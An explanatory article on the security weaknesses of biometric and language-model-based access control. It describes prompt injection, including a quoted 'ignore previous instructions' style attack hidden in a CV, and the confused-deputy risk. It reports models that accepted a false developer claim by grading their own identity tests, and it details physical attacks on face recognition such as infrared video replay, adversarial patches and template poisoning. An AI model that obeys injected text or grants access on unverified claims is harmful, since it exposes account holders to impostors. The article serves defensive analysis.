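# Security vulnerabilities of biometric and language-model-based access control

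## How exact checks, face matching and language models decide on access

Access control means deciding who may enter a place, open an account or use a resource. Computers have mostly done this by exact comparison, such as checking whether a typed password matches a stored record. Face recognition instead compares a new image of a person with stored data and accepts a resemblance that is close enough. Language models, a more recent option, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text they receive. A company can give a model a request in ordinary words and let the model's interpretation determine what happens next.

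Any access decision has two parts. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when a cash machine checks a customer's PIN. Authorisation decides what an identified person or program may do, as when the bank's software lets the same customer withdraw £200 but not £2,000. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the authentication standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines authentication as proof that the person controls something, such as a password or a device, that the service has already tied to an account. This is narrower than knowing who someone is. The two parts can fail separately. A thief with a stolen PIN defeats authentication even if every authorisation rule works as written, and a clerk who logs in legitimately may be able to open the payroll because somebody wrote a careless authorisation rule.

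Organisations usually leave authorisation to a policy engine, ordinary software that applies written access rules and gives the same answer to the same input. The rules may depend on roles, so that managers can approve documents and other staff can only submit them. They may also depend on circumstances. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who may open patient records only during working hours and on hospital premises. In Cedar, a language for writing such rules, every request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cedar grants a request exactly when at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

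### Exact checks

Suppose that Ana, a bank customer, wants to log in to her account. The bank needs an enrolled reference, which is data about her that it stored in advance and can compare with later login attempts. When she first chose her password, the bank's software combined it with a salt (a random value that differs from account to account) and ran the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string and is practically impossible to reverse. The bank stores the salt and the hash, but not the password. At each login it repeats the calculation on whatever Ana types and accepts the password only if the two hashes are identical. A single wrong letter produces an entirely different hash, so the bank rejects a nearly correct password just as it would any other wrong one.

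With a digital signature, Ana's phone and the bank don't need to share a secret. The phone holds a private key, and the bank holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. At each login, the bank sends a nonce, a value it has not used before with that key. The phone signs the nonce, and the bank accepts the login if the public key shows that the signature is valid for that nonce. Replaying an old login fails because the nonce has changed, and a thief who copied the bank's public keys could not log in with them.

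Exact checks still have weaknesses. People choose guessable passwords and type them into counterfeit websites, and Temoshok and colleagues state that passwords do not resist phishing. But an attacker has to obtain or guess the secret, because neither persuasion nor a close resemblance can pass an exact comparison.

### Face matching

Two images of the same face always differ somewhat because of light, angle, expression and sensor noise, so an exact comparison would reject almost everyone, including the account's rightful owner. A biometric system, which recognises people by bodily or behavioural traits, therefore has to tolerate some difference between the new measurement and the stored one.

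If Ana's bank uses her face, her enrolled reference is a face template, a list of numbers that a face recognition model computed from her picture at enrolment. On every later visit, the system captures a new image and computes a new template from it. Detection software first finds the face and marks a few landmarks, typically five. Alignment then rotates and scales the face so that these landmarks sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists a further step here, which evens out differences in how one person looks from picture to picture. Finally, a neural network converts the small, upright picture into the new template.

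*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how face matching reduces a surveillance scene from about 2 million pixel values to 12,544 pixels in the aligned face, then to 512 numbers in the template, and finally to a single similarity score. At four bytes per number, the template takes up about 2 KB. Those 512 numbers must capture everything the system uses to tell Ana from other people. The network learned during training to give similar lists to pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people, and no engineer chose what each number stands for.

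The comparison that follows is simple arithmetic. Most systems treat the two templates, x and y, as arrows and measure how nearly they point the same way, using the cosine similarity

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where the top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the arrows' lengths. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. With toy templates of three numbers, an enrolled (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a new (0.8, 0.6, 0) score 0.96, while the same reference and (0, 0.6, 0.8) score 0.48. Some systems calculate a distance instead, as *CipherFace* (2025) describes, and then a low number means a good match.

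The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score exceeds it. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance design, uses 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people in crowds, uses 0.72, with templates of the same length from the same family of networks. The toy score of 0.48 would therefore be a match only in *City Sentinel*. *Drishti* is not necessarily twice as strict, because separately trained networks do not share a scale. Ana's bank compares her new template with the stored one and accepts a score above its own threshold.

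Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Operators who care about security generally favour a low FMR, since a wrongly rejected customer can try again or use another method. At its threshold of 0.72, *Drishti* found 81% of the true matches in a test on 200 pairs of images, which implies an FNMR of 19% on that set. A test this small cannot reveal much about rare false matches. NIST adds, in slides on demographic differences, that a system normally applies one fixed threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the photo. The same threshold can then produce different error rates for different groups.

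The FMR measures how often one person happens to resemble another closely enough to match, so it does not cover somebody who is trying to look like Ana. Apple's Face ID, for example, unlocks an iPhone by projecting thousands of invisible dots onto the face, taking an infrared image, and comparing the resulting representation with the enrolled one. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, a random person has a chance of less than 1 in 1,000,000 of unlocking someone else's phone, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. Apple adds that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The figure for random strangers does not limit how likely a determined impostor with a good mask is to succeed, and Apple relies on a separate neural network to resist masks and photos.

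The enrolled reference can also change over time. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, if Face ID rejects a face that came close to matching and the user enters the passcode straight afterwards, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data. This helps Face ID adapt to changes such as beards and make-up, but it also makes the reference depend partly on the system's own later matching decisions, which is not true of a password hash.

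So far Ana has said who she is and the system has compared her with one template, which is called one-to-one comparison, or verification. In one-to-many comparison, or identification, the person claims no identity and the system searches everyone enrolled. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this search as a ranking of all stored templates by similarity. Some template always ranks first, even when the person never enrolled, so the best score must still reach a threshold, as Busch explains in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*. A false match also becomes more likely as the system searches more templates. If a matcher wrongly accepted one comparison in a million, and the comparisons were independent, a search through 50,000 templates would find a false match for about 5% of strangers. A door that recognises staff without a badge therefore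 needs a much lower false match rate per comparison than a phone with one owner.

Temoshok and colleagues write that biometric comparison is probabilistic, while password and key checks are deterministic. They add that a face is not secret, since anyone can photograph it. This is partly why NIST accepts biometrics only with a physical authenticator.

### Interpretation by a language model

Suppose the bank's help chat uses a language model. Ana writes that she has lost her phone and cannot log in, and asks for a login link at a new email address. The bank's application combines its instructions to the model, any context it has collected and Ana's message into one text. The model processes all of it together and generates an answer. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) formally defines the input as the user's prompt, external context and the available tools, and the output as either a reply in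 natural language or a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out. A language-model gate is a system in which the model's interpretation of a request decides or triggers access.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, built a language-model system that decides on smartphone permissions, such as an app's request to use the microphone. The phone's owner writes a short statement of preferences, for example that apps may use location data only for navigation. The system adds the app's name, the resource it wants and the circumstances of the request, and the model returns a decision with a reason. Zisad's *LLMAC* trained a model on 10,000 synthetic access records until it could turn a user, an action, a resource and a context into "allow" or "deny" with an explanation. In designs like these, the approval is a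 word in a particular field of the output. In Ana's case, it might be a tool call that sends the link.

Face recognition compares a new image with an enrolled reference, using a learned, probabilistic function. A language-model gate may have no reference for the requester at all, so it is harder to say what the bank has stored about Ana and what the model compares. If Ana logged in with a key before the chat opened, an exact check has already established who she is, and the model can take her identity as given. If she did not, and nobody has connected the chat to her account record, the model has only her message, which anyone could have written.

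Some language-model gates produce a number that looks like a similarity score. Groschupp and colleagues read the probability the model assigned to its own decision, which can be used to refer doubtful cases to the phone's owner. A face score measures closeness to something the system stored before the request arrived, whereas this probability measures how likely the model is to output one word rather than another given its whole input, including any part the requester wrote. Repeatability differs too. An operator can set a model to choose its most likely answer every time, which makes identical inputs give consistent results, but two phrasings of one request may still get different answers.

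### Four jobs for a language model

"AI-based access control" can mean several arrangements, and the risks depend on which job the model has.

In judging identity, the model decides whether the requester is who they claim to be. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested this with five models and no outside evidence. All five rejected the bare claim that the user was one of their developers. The researchers then asked each model for a test that could settle it. Claude refused to give one, and ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded answers that drew on public technical material, and accepted the claim. Their judgements were circular because the same model set the test, marked it and decided who the person was, with no record to check the answers against. The experiment shows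 that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

Judging permission means deciding whether a person or program may do something, assuming their identity is already settled. The smartphone gate and *LLMAC* both make this kind of judgement. Abbas and Xu found some separation between judging identity and judging permission. Llama still refused requests for passwords and server details after it had accepted the false developer, and Qwen and Mistral, when asked, denied that the new status unlocked anything. The denials are weak evidence because the models were describing what they would do, and the chat was not connected to any real account or tool.

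A language model can also write the access rules without deciding individual requests. In *AutoCedar*, a model drafts Cedar rules from a plain-language description, and a policy engine applies them to each request. The requester's words never reach the model, so nobody can persuade it to grant access. However, any mistake in the rules will affect every request they apply to. For example, Vatsa and colleagues discuss a requirement that band members be allowed to download tracks from their album. A draft that checks only whether the user has the role "band member" looks correct but also gives access to members of every other band. In their system, a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves small pieces of the intended meaning before the model writes the policy. The system then uses formal methods to check the finished policy against those pieces. It matched the reference policy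 in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The model's remaining job is to carry out the change, such as resetting a password, replacing an email address or opening a door. It may do this without explicitly judging identity or permission, and safety depends on whether other software checks the action before it takes effect. That check was missing in the Instagram account recovery case. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), an AI-assisted support tool sent password reset links to addresses that did not match the ones on file.

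Real products often combine these jobs. Ana's chat assistant would do three of them in one reply if it accepted what she said, decided that account holders may change their address, and sent the link.

### Names for the attacks

Attacks on face recognition differ in where the false material enters the system. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the sensor a photo, a screen, a mask or another fake. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, automatically looks for such fakes. Busch distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, from concealers, who want it not to match them to their own stored reference. Only impostors gain access to an account such as Ana's.

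In camera-feed injection, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the system. NIST's term "injection attack" is slightly broader and covers any untrusted biometric data or media that an attacker supplies to a program. Checks that look for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss a camera-feed injection, because the injected file may show neither.

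Prompt injection is text that a language model was meant to treat as data but follows as an instruction. Groschupp and colleagues give the example of an app that, just before asking for a permission, displays a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and grant access. They assumed that apps would not do this, so their results apply only when nobody is trying to trick the model. An impostor who tells the bank's assistant "I am Ana" is lying rather than injecting a prompt, and that lie works on any gate that has no record to check it against.

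## What theory says about the weak points of each system

A false image can enter a face recognition system at the lens or just behind it, but an attacker who reaches the software has more options. *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) identifies eight points of attack in biometric authentication, using fingerprints as its example. Four are components: the sensor, the feature extractor (the program that turns an image into a template), the matcher that compares templates, and the database that stores them. Three are the links that carry data between these components, and the eighth is the final decision as it passes from the matcher to the door or account.

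A direct attack targets the sensor, and an indirect attack targets any of the other seven points. According to *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022), a direct attack requires no knowledge of the matching algorithm or the template format. An indirect attack requires some knowledge of the system's internal workings and usually physical access to some of its parts. Anyone with a photo of Ana can try it on the bank's camera, but replacing her stored template requires getting into the bank's database. Indirect attacks become easier when customers use their own phones or laptops, because an attacker then controls both the camera and the link behind it.

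A weakness at one point can also help an attacker at another. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey, 2018) describes experiments in which researchers made fake fingers from stored fingerprint templates and gained access in over 75% of attempts. An attacker who steals templates from the database can therefore use them to fool the sensor. The result concerns one fingerprint matcher, so the percentage does not carry over to faces. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) states more generally that data stolen from one biometric system may help an attacker against another, however secure the other system is.

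### The same map for a language-model gate

A language-model gate has different parts from a face recognition system. The model's input contains the request and the system instructions (the operator's standing directions). It may also contain retrieved context (documents or records the application looks up) and memory (notes saved from earlier conversations). The model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. In output parsing, ordinary software extracts a decision from the model's answer, and a tool call then carries out that decision. The table matches these seven parts with the eight points in a face recognition system.

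| Point | Part of the face system | Attack | Nearest part of a language-model gate | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera | Show a photo or mask | Request | Make a false claim or write an instruction to the model |
| 2 | Link from camera to feature extractor | Feed in a false or recorded video | Retrieved context | Hide an instruction in a document that the application will add to the input |
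| 3 | Feature extractor | Substitute a program that produces a chosen template | Model weights | Alter the model so that it misinterprets certain requests |
| 4 | Link from extractor to matcher | Swap the new template for another | No separate part | – |
| 5 | Matcher | Force a high score | Model weights and system instructions | Alter how the model judges requests, or the criteria it applies |
| 6 | Stored templates | Add or replace a template | Memory | Plant a false statement that affects later requests |
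| 7 | Link from database to matcher | Change the stored template in transit | Retrieved context | Change an account record on its way to the model |
| 8 | Final decision | Turn a rejection into an acceptance | Output parsing and tool call | Cause the software to misread a refusal as approval, or change the details of the action |

The two systems correspond only loosely in places. The entries for memory, model weights and output parsing are inferred from how such gates work, not from recorded attacks. Point 4 has no counterpart because a language model interprets and judges a request in one computation, so no template passes between two programs. Memory persists between visits, as a template database does, but a note that "the customer has a new email address" may record only what somebody typed.

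The bigger difference is that an outsider can influence more parts of a language-model system than of a biometric one. Somebody holding a mask up to a camera cannot change the match threshold or replace a user's stored template, but somebody typing into a chat window may affect what the assistant saves in memory, what it writes in its answer and which address it puts in a tool call. The distinction between direct and indirect attacks therefore works poorly for language-model systems, since an attacker may influence several internal parts without breaking into any of them.

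Joshi and colleagues expanded the map of biometric weak points to 16, partly to include the software that protects templates and the links used at enrolment. They also discuss insiders, such as an administrator who enrols an attacker under a false identity, lowers the match threshold, or misuses the exception procedure for legitimate users whom the system cannot recognise. Account recovery is one such procedure. If a bank has a chat assistant handle it, the assistant has some of a trusted employee's powers, and outsiders can talk to it repeatedly.

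### What an error rate promises

Suppose that an impostor has a chance p of matching Ana's template on one try. The chance of failing is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the highest that NIST's guidelines allow, a stranger presenting their own biometric has about a 0.05% chance of being accepted within 5 tries and a 1% chance within 100. When the chance is small, it is roughly the number of tries times the FMR, which is why a limit on failed attempts is effective against such strangers.

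Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, derives the same formula for a database search, where n is the number of people enrolled. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, one search of 1,000 people has a 9.5% chance of falsely matching someone who isn't enrolled. In Daugman's own example, a system that wrongly accepts 1 comparison in 1,000 would produce at least one false match in 18% of searches of 200 people and 86% of searches of 2,000. To keep the same false-match risk, a system that searches n people needs to be roughly n times as accurate as one that checks a single claimed identity.

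These figures apply only if the operator keeps the same threshold for both jobs. According to *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, a paper on iris recognition, systems that search databases must apply a stricter criterion than systems that check one identity. A stricter criterion also causes more false non-matches, and how many more depends on the system. The paper's iris method needs only minute adjustments, even for a national database.

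The formula gives attackers better odds when they use fakes. If a system accepts a certain kind of mask 7% of the time, the ceiling NIST recommends for fakes, an attacker has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries and about a 52% chance in ten.

Real attempts are seldom independent, though. If one stranger in 10,000 looks so much like Ana that the system always accepts them, and nobody else ever matches, the FMR is still 1 in 10,000. But a random stranger who tries 100 times has a 0.01% chance of getting in, not 1%, because every try gives the same result. Similarly, if 7% of masks always work and the rest never do, ten tries with a single mask succeed 7% of the time. An attacker who makes a new mask after each failure, or learns from each one, could do much better, possibly better than the 52% expected from ten independent tries.

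ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for measuring biometric error rates, warns that estimates of the acceptance rate over several attempts ignore correlations between those attempts when they are based on single comparisons, and are sometimes quite inaccurate. It requires testers to measure that rate directly by running sequences of attempts under the system's actual rules.

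Comparisons with different people in a database are not independent either. ISO/IEC notes that face recognition sometimes produces much higher false match rates between people born in the same country than between people from distant places. Identical twins, who account for about 3 or 4 in every 1,000 births, can also raise the rate. Some systems may have "golden faces", a small set of faces involved in most of the false matches. A system with an average false match rate of 1 in 10,000 could then have a customer whom 1 in 100 strangers can match.

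Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, calculated how much this matters to an attacker who would be happy to match anyone enrolled. They assume that the attacker learns only whether each try succeeded and does not adapt. If matches with different enrolled people are independent, the median number of tries needed is about

ln 2 / (N × FMR),

where N is the number of people enrolled and ln 2 is about 0.69. With 1,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, that is 7 tries. Without the independence assumption, their bounds run from about 6 tries to about 6,900. The high end describes a database in which the same few strangers match everybody, so that enrolling more people gives an attacker no new opportunities. The low end describes one in which each enrolled person is open to different strangers. For this kind of attacker, assuming independence comes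 close to assuming the worst.

Durbet and colleagues add that an attacker who adapts to the system could need fewer tries, though the number would depend on the system. They also consider an attacker who has copied a protected template database and can test guesses on a private computer, where no lockout applies. Even with an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, the median attack on a single template would take about 693,000 guesses, which is a small number for a computer. To meet a standard of security similar to that of cryptography, they write, a system would need an FMR below 1 in 2¹²⁸, and they know of no biometric system that comes near it.

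### Impostors who make no effort

Testers normally measure the false match rate (FMR) with zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces for comparison with somebody else's template. In the ISO/IEC standard's example, people in an ordinary signature test sign their own names and do not try to forge anyone else's. The standard explicitly leaves out people trying to subvert the system. It allows testers to report a separate FMR for a particular degree of imitation but does not define how skilled the imitators should be.

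The false match rate (FMR) doesn't account for attackers who use masks or printed photos, or for one who searches 1,000 customers' profile pictures for the person he most resembles. Temoshok and colleagues say the FMR alone does not provide enough confidence in who is logging in, partly because it makes no allowance for active impersonation.

None of this shows how often such attackers succeed. Europol points out that most vulnerabilities described in academic research are still at the laboratory testing stage, and that their existence does not mean deployed systems are weak.

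A language-model gate lacks even the limited assurance that a false match rate (FMR) gives a biometric system. Testers can estimate an FMR because each person has one face and a zero-effort impostor does not choose which face to present. They can recruit people who resemble the system's future users, compare them with one another's templates and count the mistakes. A language-model gate takes as input whatever the requester writes. A 20-word message using a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10⁶⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but testers have no natural population of sensible messages to sample, and an attacker would not pick a message at random anyway.

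It can also be impossible to tell from the message alone whether accepting it would be a mistake, because the same request for a login link is reasonable if Ana sends it and an attack if anyone else does.

Researchers can still measure how often a fixed set of attack messages works against a particular model. The result depends on which attacks they include, so it is more like the 7% acceptance rate for a mask than like a false match rate. If they draw 1,000 messages at random from a large collection and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the messages in that collection would work. That bound does not apply to new messages that someone writes after studying the failures.

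### Instructions and data in one stream

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to the way applications combine their own instructions and outside material into one text. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

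Nothing enforces a boundary between the bank's instructions and the customer's words at any step. The application may label them, and developers can train the model to prioritize one over the other, but the labels are part of the text and the priority is a learned tendency. A policy engine, by contrast, keeps its rules separate from the requests it checks, so nothing in a request can become a rule.

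David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden text as an instruction. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes text that the recruiter's system later processes, without ever using the system. At Ana's bank, the same attack could arrive in an email or a payment reference that the application retrieves while answering her.

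Developers can reduce the risk by marking outside material as data, training models to give it less weight, or using attack detectors. David C considers these methods helpful but argues that they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

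This argument rests on how current models work, and it doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed. A well-trained model might follow one injected instruction in ten or one in 100,000, and only testing can establish the rate. David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, without claiming that a solution is impossible.

### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does little harm if the model can only produce text, but a model that can take other actions may take them for whoever wrote the instruction. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with extensive permissions uses them on behalf of somebody who lacks them. For example, a backup program may have permission to read every file on a company's server. If the program checks only its own permissions, an employee who cannot open the payroll file can get a copy by asking the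 program to copy it into a personal folder.

The bank's assistant could be a deputy of the same kind. An impostor cannot send a login link for Ana's account, but the assistant can. When it makes the tool call, the bank's email system receives a properly formed request from an authorized program. Nothing in the request shows that it originated with a stranger, whether the stranger used prompt injection or simply lied about being Ana. In Abbas and Xu's experiment, some models invented their own identity tests. Abbas and Xu distinguish these tests from the confused deputy problem because the model reaches a false conclusion about the user before it performs any privileged action.

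Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it pass on the requester's identity, so that the system holding the files can check that person's permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no known change to the model provides a comparable fix. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit the harm with ordinary software. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between two programmers that a model processing information from somebody should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant could not change an account while reading a message from someone who has not logged in.

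The rule is awkward for account recovery. Ana really has lost her phone, and somebody or something has to give her access that she cannot currently prove she should have. Under the rule, the language model should not do this based on the conversation, but the rule does not supply the missing proof of identity.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Many programmers first learn how a system can confuse data with instructions by studying SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website builds a command by placing a visitor's search term between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the search term early, and the database will treat the rest of their text as part of the command. An attacker may then be able to copy or alter the whole database.

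Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because in both cases a developer combines trusted instructions with untrusted text, and a component with more privileges than the attacker acts on the result. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protection against it. David C suggests the same could happen with prompt injection as companies add language models to most kinds of software.

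The comparison does not extend to the remedy. SQL has an exact grammar, and a database engine handles commands and values differently. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The engine has already parsed the command, so it treats the text as a value, whatever characters the text contains. Developers can apply this fix throughout a program and inspect the code to confirm that they have. David C reports that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

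A language model has no such blank space. It must process the meaning of Ana's message to answer it, and the message affects the output through the same calculation as the bank's instructions. A developer who thinks of prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection may expect a filter or a product to eliminate it, and may then give the model powers that would be safe only if prompt injection had been eliminated.

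Even completely separating instructions from data would not stop an impostor who falsely claims to be an authorized user, because the claim contains no instruction.

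## Laboratory attacks on face recognition

In a laboratory attack, researchers give themselves some access, such as a photo of the victim or a copy of the recognition network, and measure how often the attack succeeds. The success rate applies only to attackers who already have that access. Some of the experiments below used commercial products, and others used research models and photos from public datasets.

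### An infrared screen in front of the camera

Many face recognition devices take pictures in near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the spectrum and is invisible to people. The device shines its own infrared light on the face, so it gets similar images by day and by night. Infrared also seemed to protect against flat fakes. An infrared camera does not pick up the light from an ordinary screen, so a phone playing a video of Ana looks black. Nobody sold a screen for infrared images, because it would have had practically no legitimate use. George and Marcel (2025), in *The Invisible Threat*, list greater resistance to presentation attacks among the advantages of near-infrared imaging.

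In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) modified an ordinary liquid crystal display to show infrared video, for less than $400. They used it against Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system for Windows computers, which by default recognised faces with its infrared camera alone. They enrolled the faces of 22 volunteers on a laptop, recorded a few seconds of infrared video of each, and played the video to the camera. They made 20 attempts per volunteer on each of three camera modules, from HP, Dell and Lenovo, and all 1,320 attempts succeeded.

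Repeated attempts on one person are not independent, so the number of volunteers matters more than the number of attempts. Even if the 22 volunteers were a random sample of users, success with all 22 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 13% of users being resistant to the attack. Still photos did not work, which Hu and colleagues attribute to Windows Hello checking how the image changes over time. In an early test on one volunteer, a low-resolution video unlocked the Lenovo module only 55% of the time.

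This attacker needs the victim's computer and infrared footage of the victim, which is much harder to find than ordinary photos. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a model to convert colour video into infrared video. When they gave it nine matched pairs of colour and infrared photos of the target, the generated video unlocked the HP module in 97.73% of attempts. With one pair, the rate was 61.25%. All the failures in the nine-pair test involved one volunteer, a white American, possibly because almost all the people in the main training dataset were from Asia. Both tests used at least one infrared photo of the target, so they do not show that social media photos alone would be enough.

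The attack failed when Hu and colleagues turned on enhanced anti-spoofing, a setting that makes Windows Hello also use its colour camera. Sign-in then takes longer and requires good light. Microsoft released a patch in April 2025. Slashdot's *Windows Hello Face Unlock No Longer Works in the Dark* reports that a security update addressing a spoofing vulnerability now requires both cameras. Hu and colleagues expect systems that measure depth by projecting a pattern of light, such as Apple's Face ID, to resist their screen-based attack, but they tried it only on Windows Hello.

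### Glasses, patches and reflections

Unlike a replayed video, an adversarial pattern need not look like the victim. Software searches for colours and shapes that shift the wearer's template in a chosen direction, and a human observer may see only a strange pair of glasses. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, credits Sharif and colleagues with founding this line of work. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), they put such patterns on eyeglass frames, which could stop a system from recognising the wearer or make it identify the wearer as somebody else.

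Avoiding recognition, known as dodging, is generally easier than impersonation, because a dodger can move the template away from their own reference in any direction, while an impostor must bring it close to one specific reference. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which printed eyeglass frames succeeded in up to 97% of dodging attacks and 75% of impersonation attacks.

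In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues designed a grey patch that a person wears on the forehead to avoid being recognised. To design it, they queried ArcFace, a widely used research model, about 10,000 times and used only the similarity scores it returned. Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

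The FaceNet result suggests that a pattern designed on one network can defeat another, but much of the effect may come from hiding the forehead. In digital tests, pasting on a piece of a stranger's forehead defeated FaceNet in 64% to 68% of comparisons and ArcFace in only about 6%. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test commercial systems, but *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes a dodging attack that used a pattern displayed on a phone and worked against commercial recognition services and a real camera. Neither method would open Ana's account, since both only prevent the system from recognizing the person using them.

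*Face De-Identification* reports that flat accessories worn by impostors are less effective against commercial systems and that liveness detection can catch them. Hu and colleagues add that researchers often design such attacks for a network they know and ignore liveness detection. Masks are an alternative, but Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe human-skin masks in *ProjAttacker* as hard to make, inconvenient to swap between users and prone to failing liveness checks.

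Some newer attacks use solid shapes or projected light. According to *Face De-Identification*, textured three-dimensional masks evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) reports that projected light patterns achieved high similarity scores on commercial systems, and that scores averaged only 14% lower in physical attacks than in digital ones. These results show that some products are vulnerable, but not how many others would resist.

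*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) adapts a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image, so that a ghost seems to stand beside the actors. In the attack, glass between the camera and the attacker's face reflects the target's face from a tablet. The attacker needs a picture of the target but no knowledge of the recognition system. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, five research models accepted between 0.04% and 13.67% of video frames. ArcFace had the highest rate, but nearly all of its matches were to an uninvolved third person. The highest rate for matching the intended target was 7.26%, with the model buffalo_l.

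An FMR of 1% is 100 times the maximum NIST allows, and a stricter threshold would probably stop more of these attacks. The experiment also used photographs on a laptop screen instead of live attackers. Three liveness detectors accepted about 80% to 96% of the frames with a strong reflection and 90% to 95% of those without one. Because the detectors usually missed the presentation attack even without the reflection, this test cannot show whether the reflection would fool a good detector.

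### One photo that matches two people

Face morphing blends pictures of two people into one image that resembles both. If an organisation accepts the image as an enrolment photo, for example in a passport application, both people may later match it. The attacker needs a willing accomplice and an enrolment procedure that lets applicants supply their own photo. Taking the photo under supervision prevents this.

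Similarity scores help explain why one image can match two people. Suppose that their templates point in unrelated directions, at 90° to each other. A template exactly halfway between them would be 45° from each and would have a similarity score of about 0.71 with both. *City Sentinel*, with its threshold of 0.35, would accept both people if its templates behaved this way, while a threshold of 0.72 would narrowly reject both. If the two people's templates already have a similarity of s, the halfway template scores

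√((1 + s) / 2)

with each of them. At s = 0.2, this is about 0.77, so an attacker benefits from finding an accomplice who looks similar. Blending two pictures does not usually produce the exact halfway template, however, and real morphs can do much worse.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka made 100 morphs with an openly available program to compare with their reflections. At an FMR of 5%, 29.5% of the morphs matched both contributors in VGG-Face, an older research model. The rates were 5% for ArcFace, 4% for buffalo_l and zero for the other two models. They also trained four morph detectors and set each to wrongly flag 3% of genuine photos. Two of them caught every morph, one missed 40% and one missed them all. The experiment used a single morphing program and a very permissive threshold, so its results are weak evidence about passport checks, but they show how much the outcome can depend on the matcher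 and detector.

### Gradual poisoning of a stored template

Some systems, such as Face ID, add new pictures to the enrolled data over time. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes an attacker who exploits these updates by presenting a series of disguised faces. Each is close enough to the stored data for the system to accept it, and each moves the range of accepted faces towards the attacker's own. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without a disguise, while still accepting the victim.

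Lovisotto and colleagues name four obstacles. The attacker has limited control over what the system stores, because lighting, camera angle and noise alter every picture. Every disguised face must also meet the update threshold. The attacker knows little about the system and has not seen the victim's template. Finally, the attack must not make sign-in noticeably worse for the victim, who might then enroll again and erase the attacker's changes.

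The simulated attacker had one photo of the victim and used coloured glasses as a disguise. To predict which disguises the system would accept, the researchers practised on other people's photos, and their first prediction was right in about 80% of cases. They tested three research networks on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, and counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photos. Over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts when the attacker knew the network, compared with about 15% when the attacker had to design the glasses using a different network.

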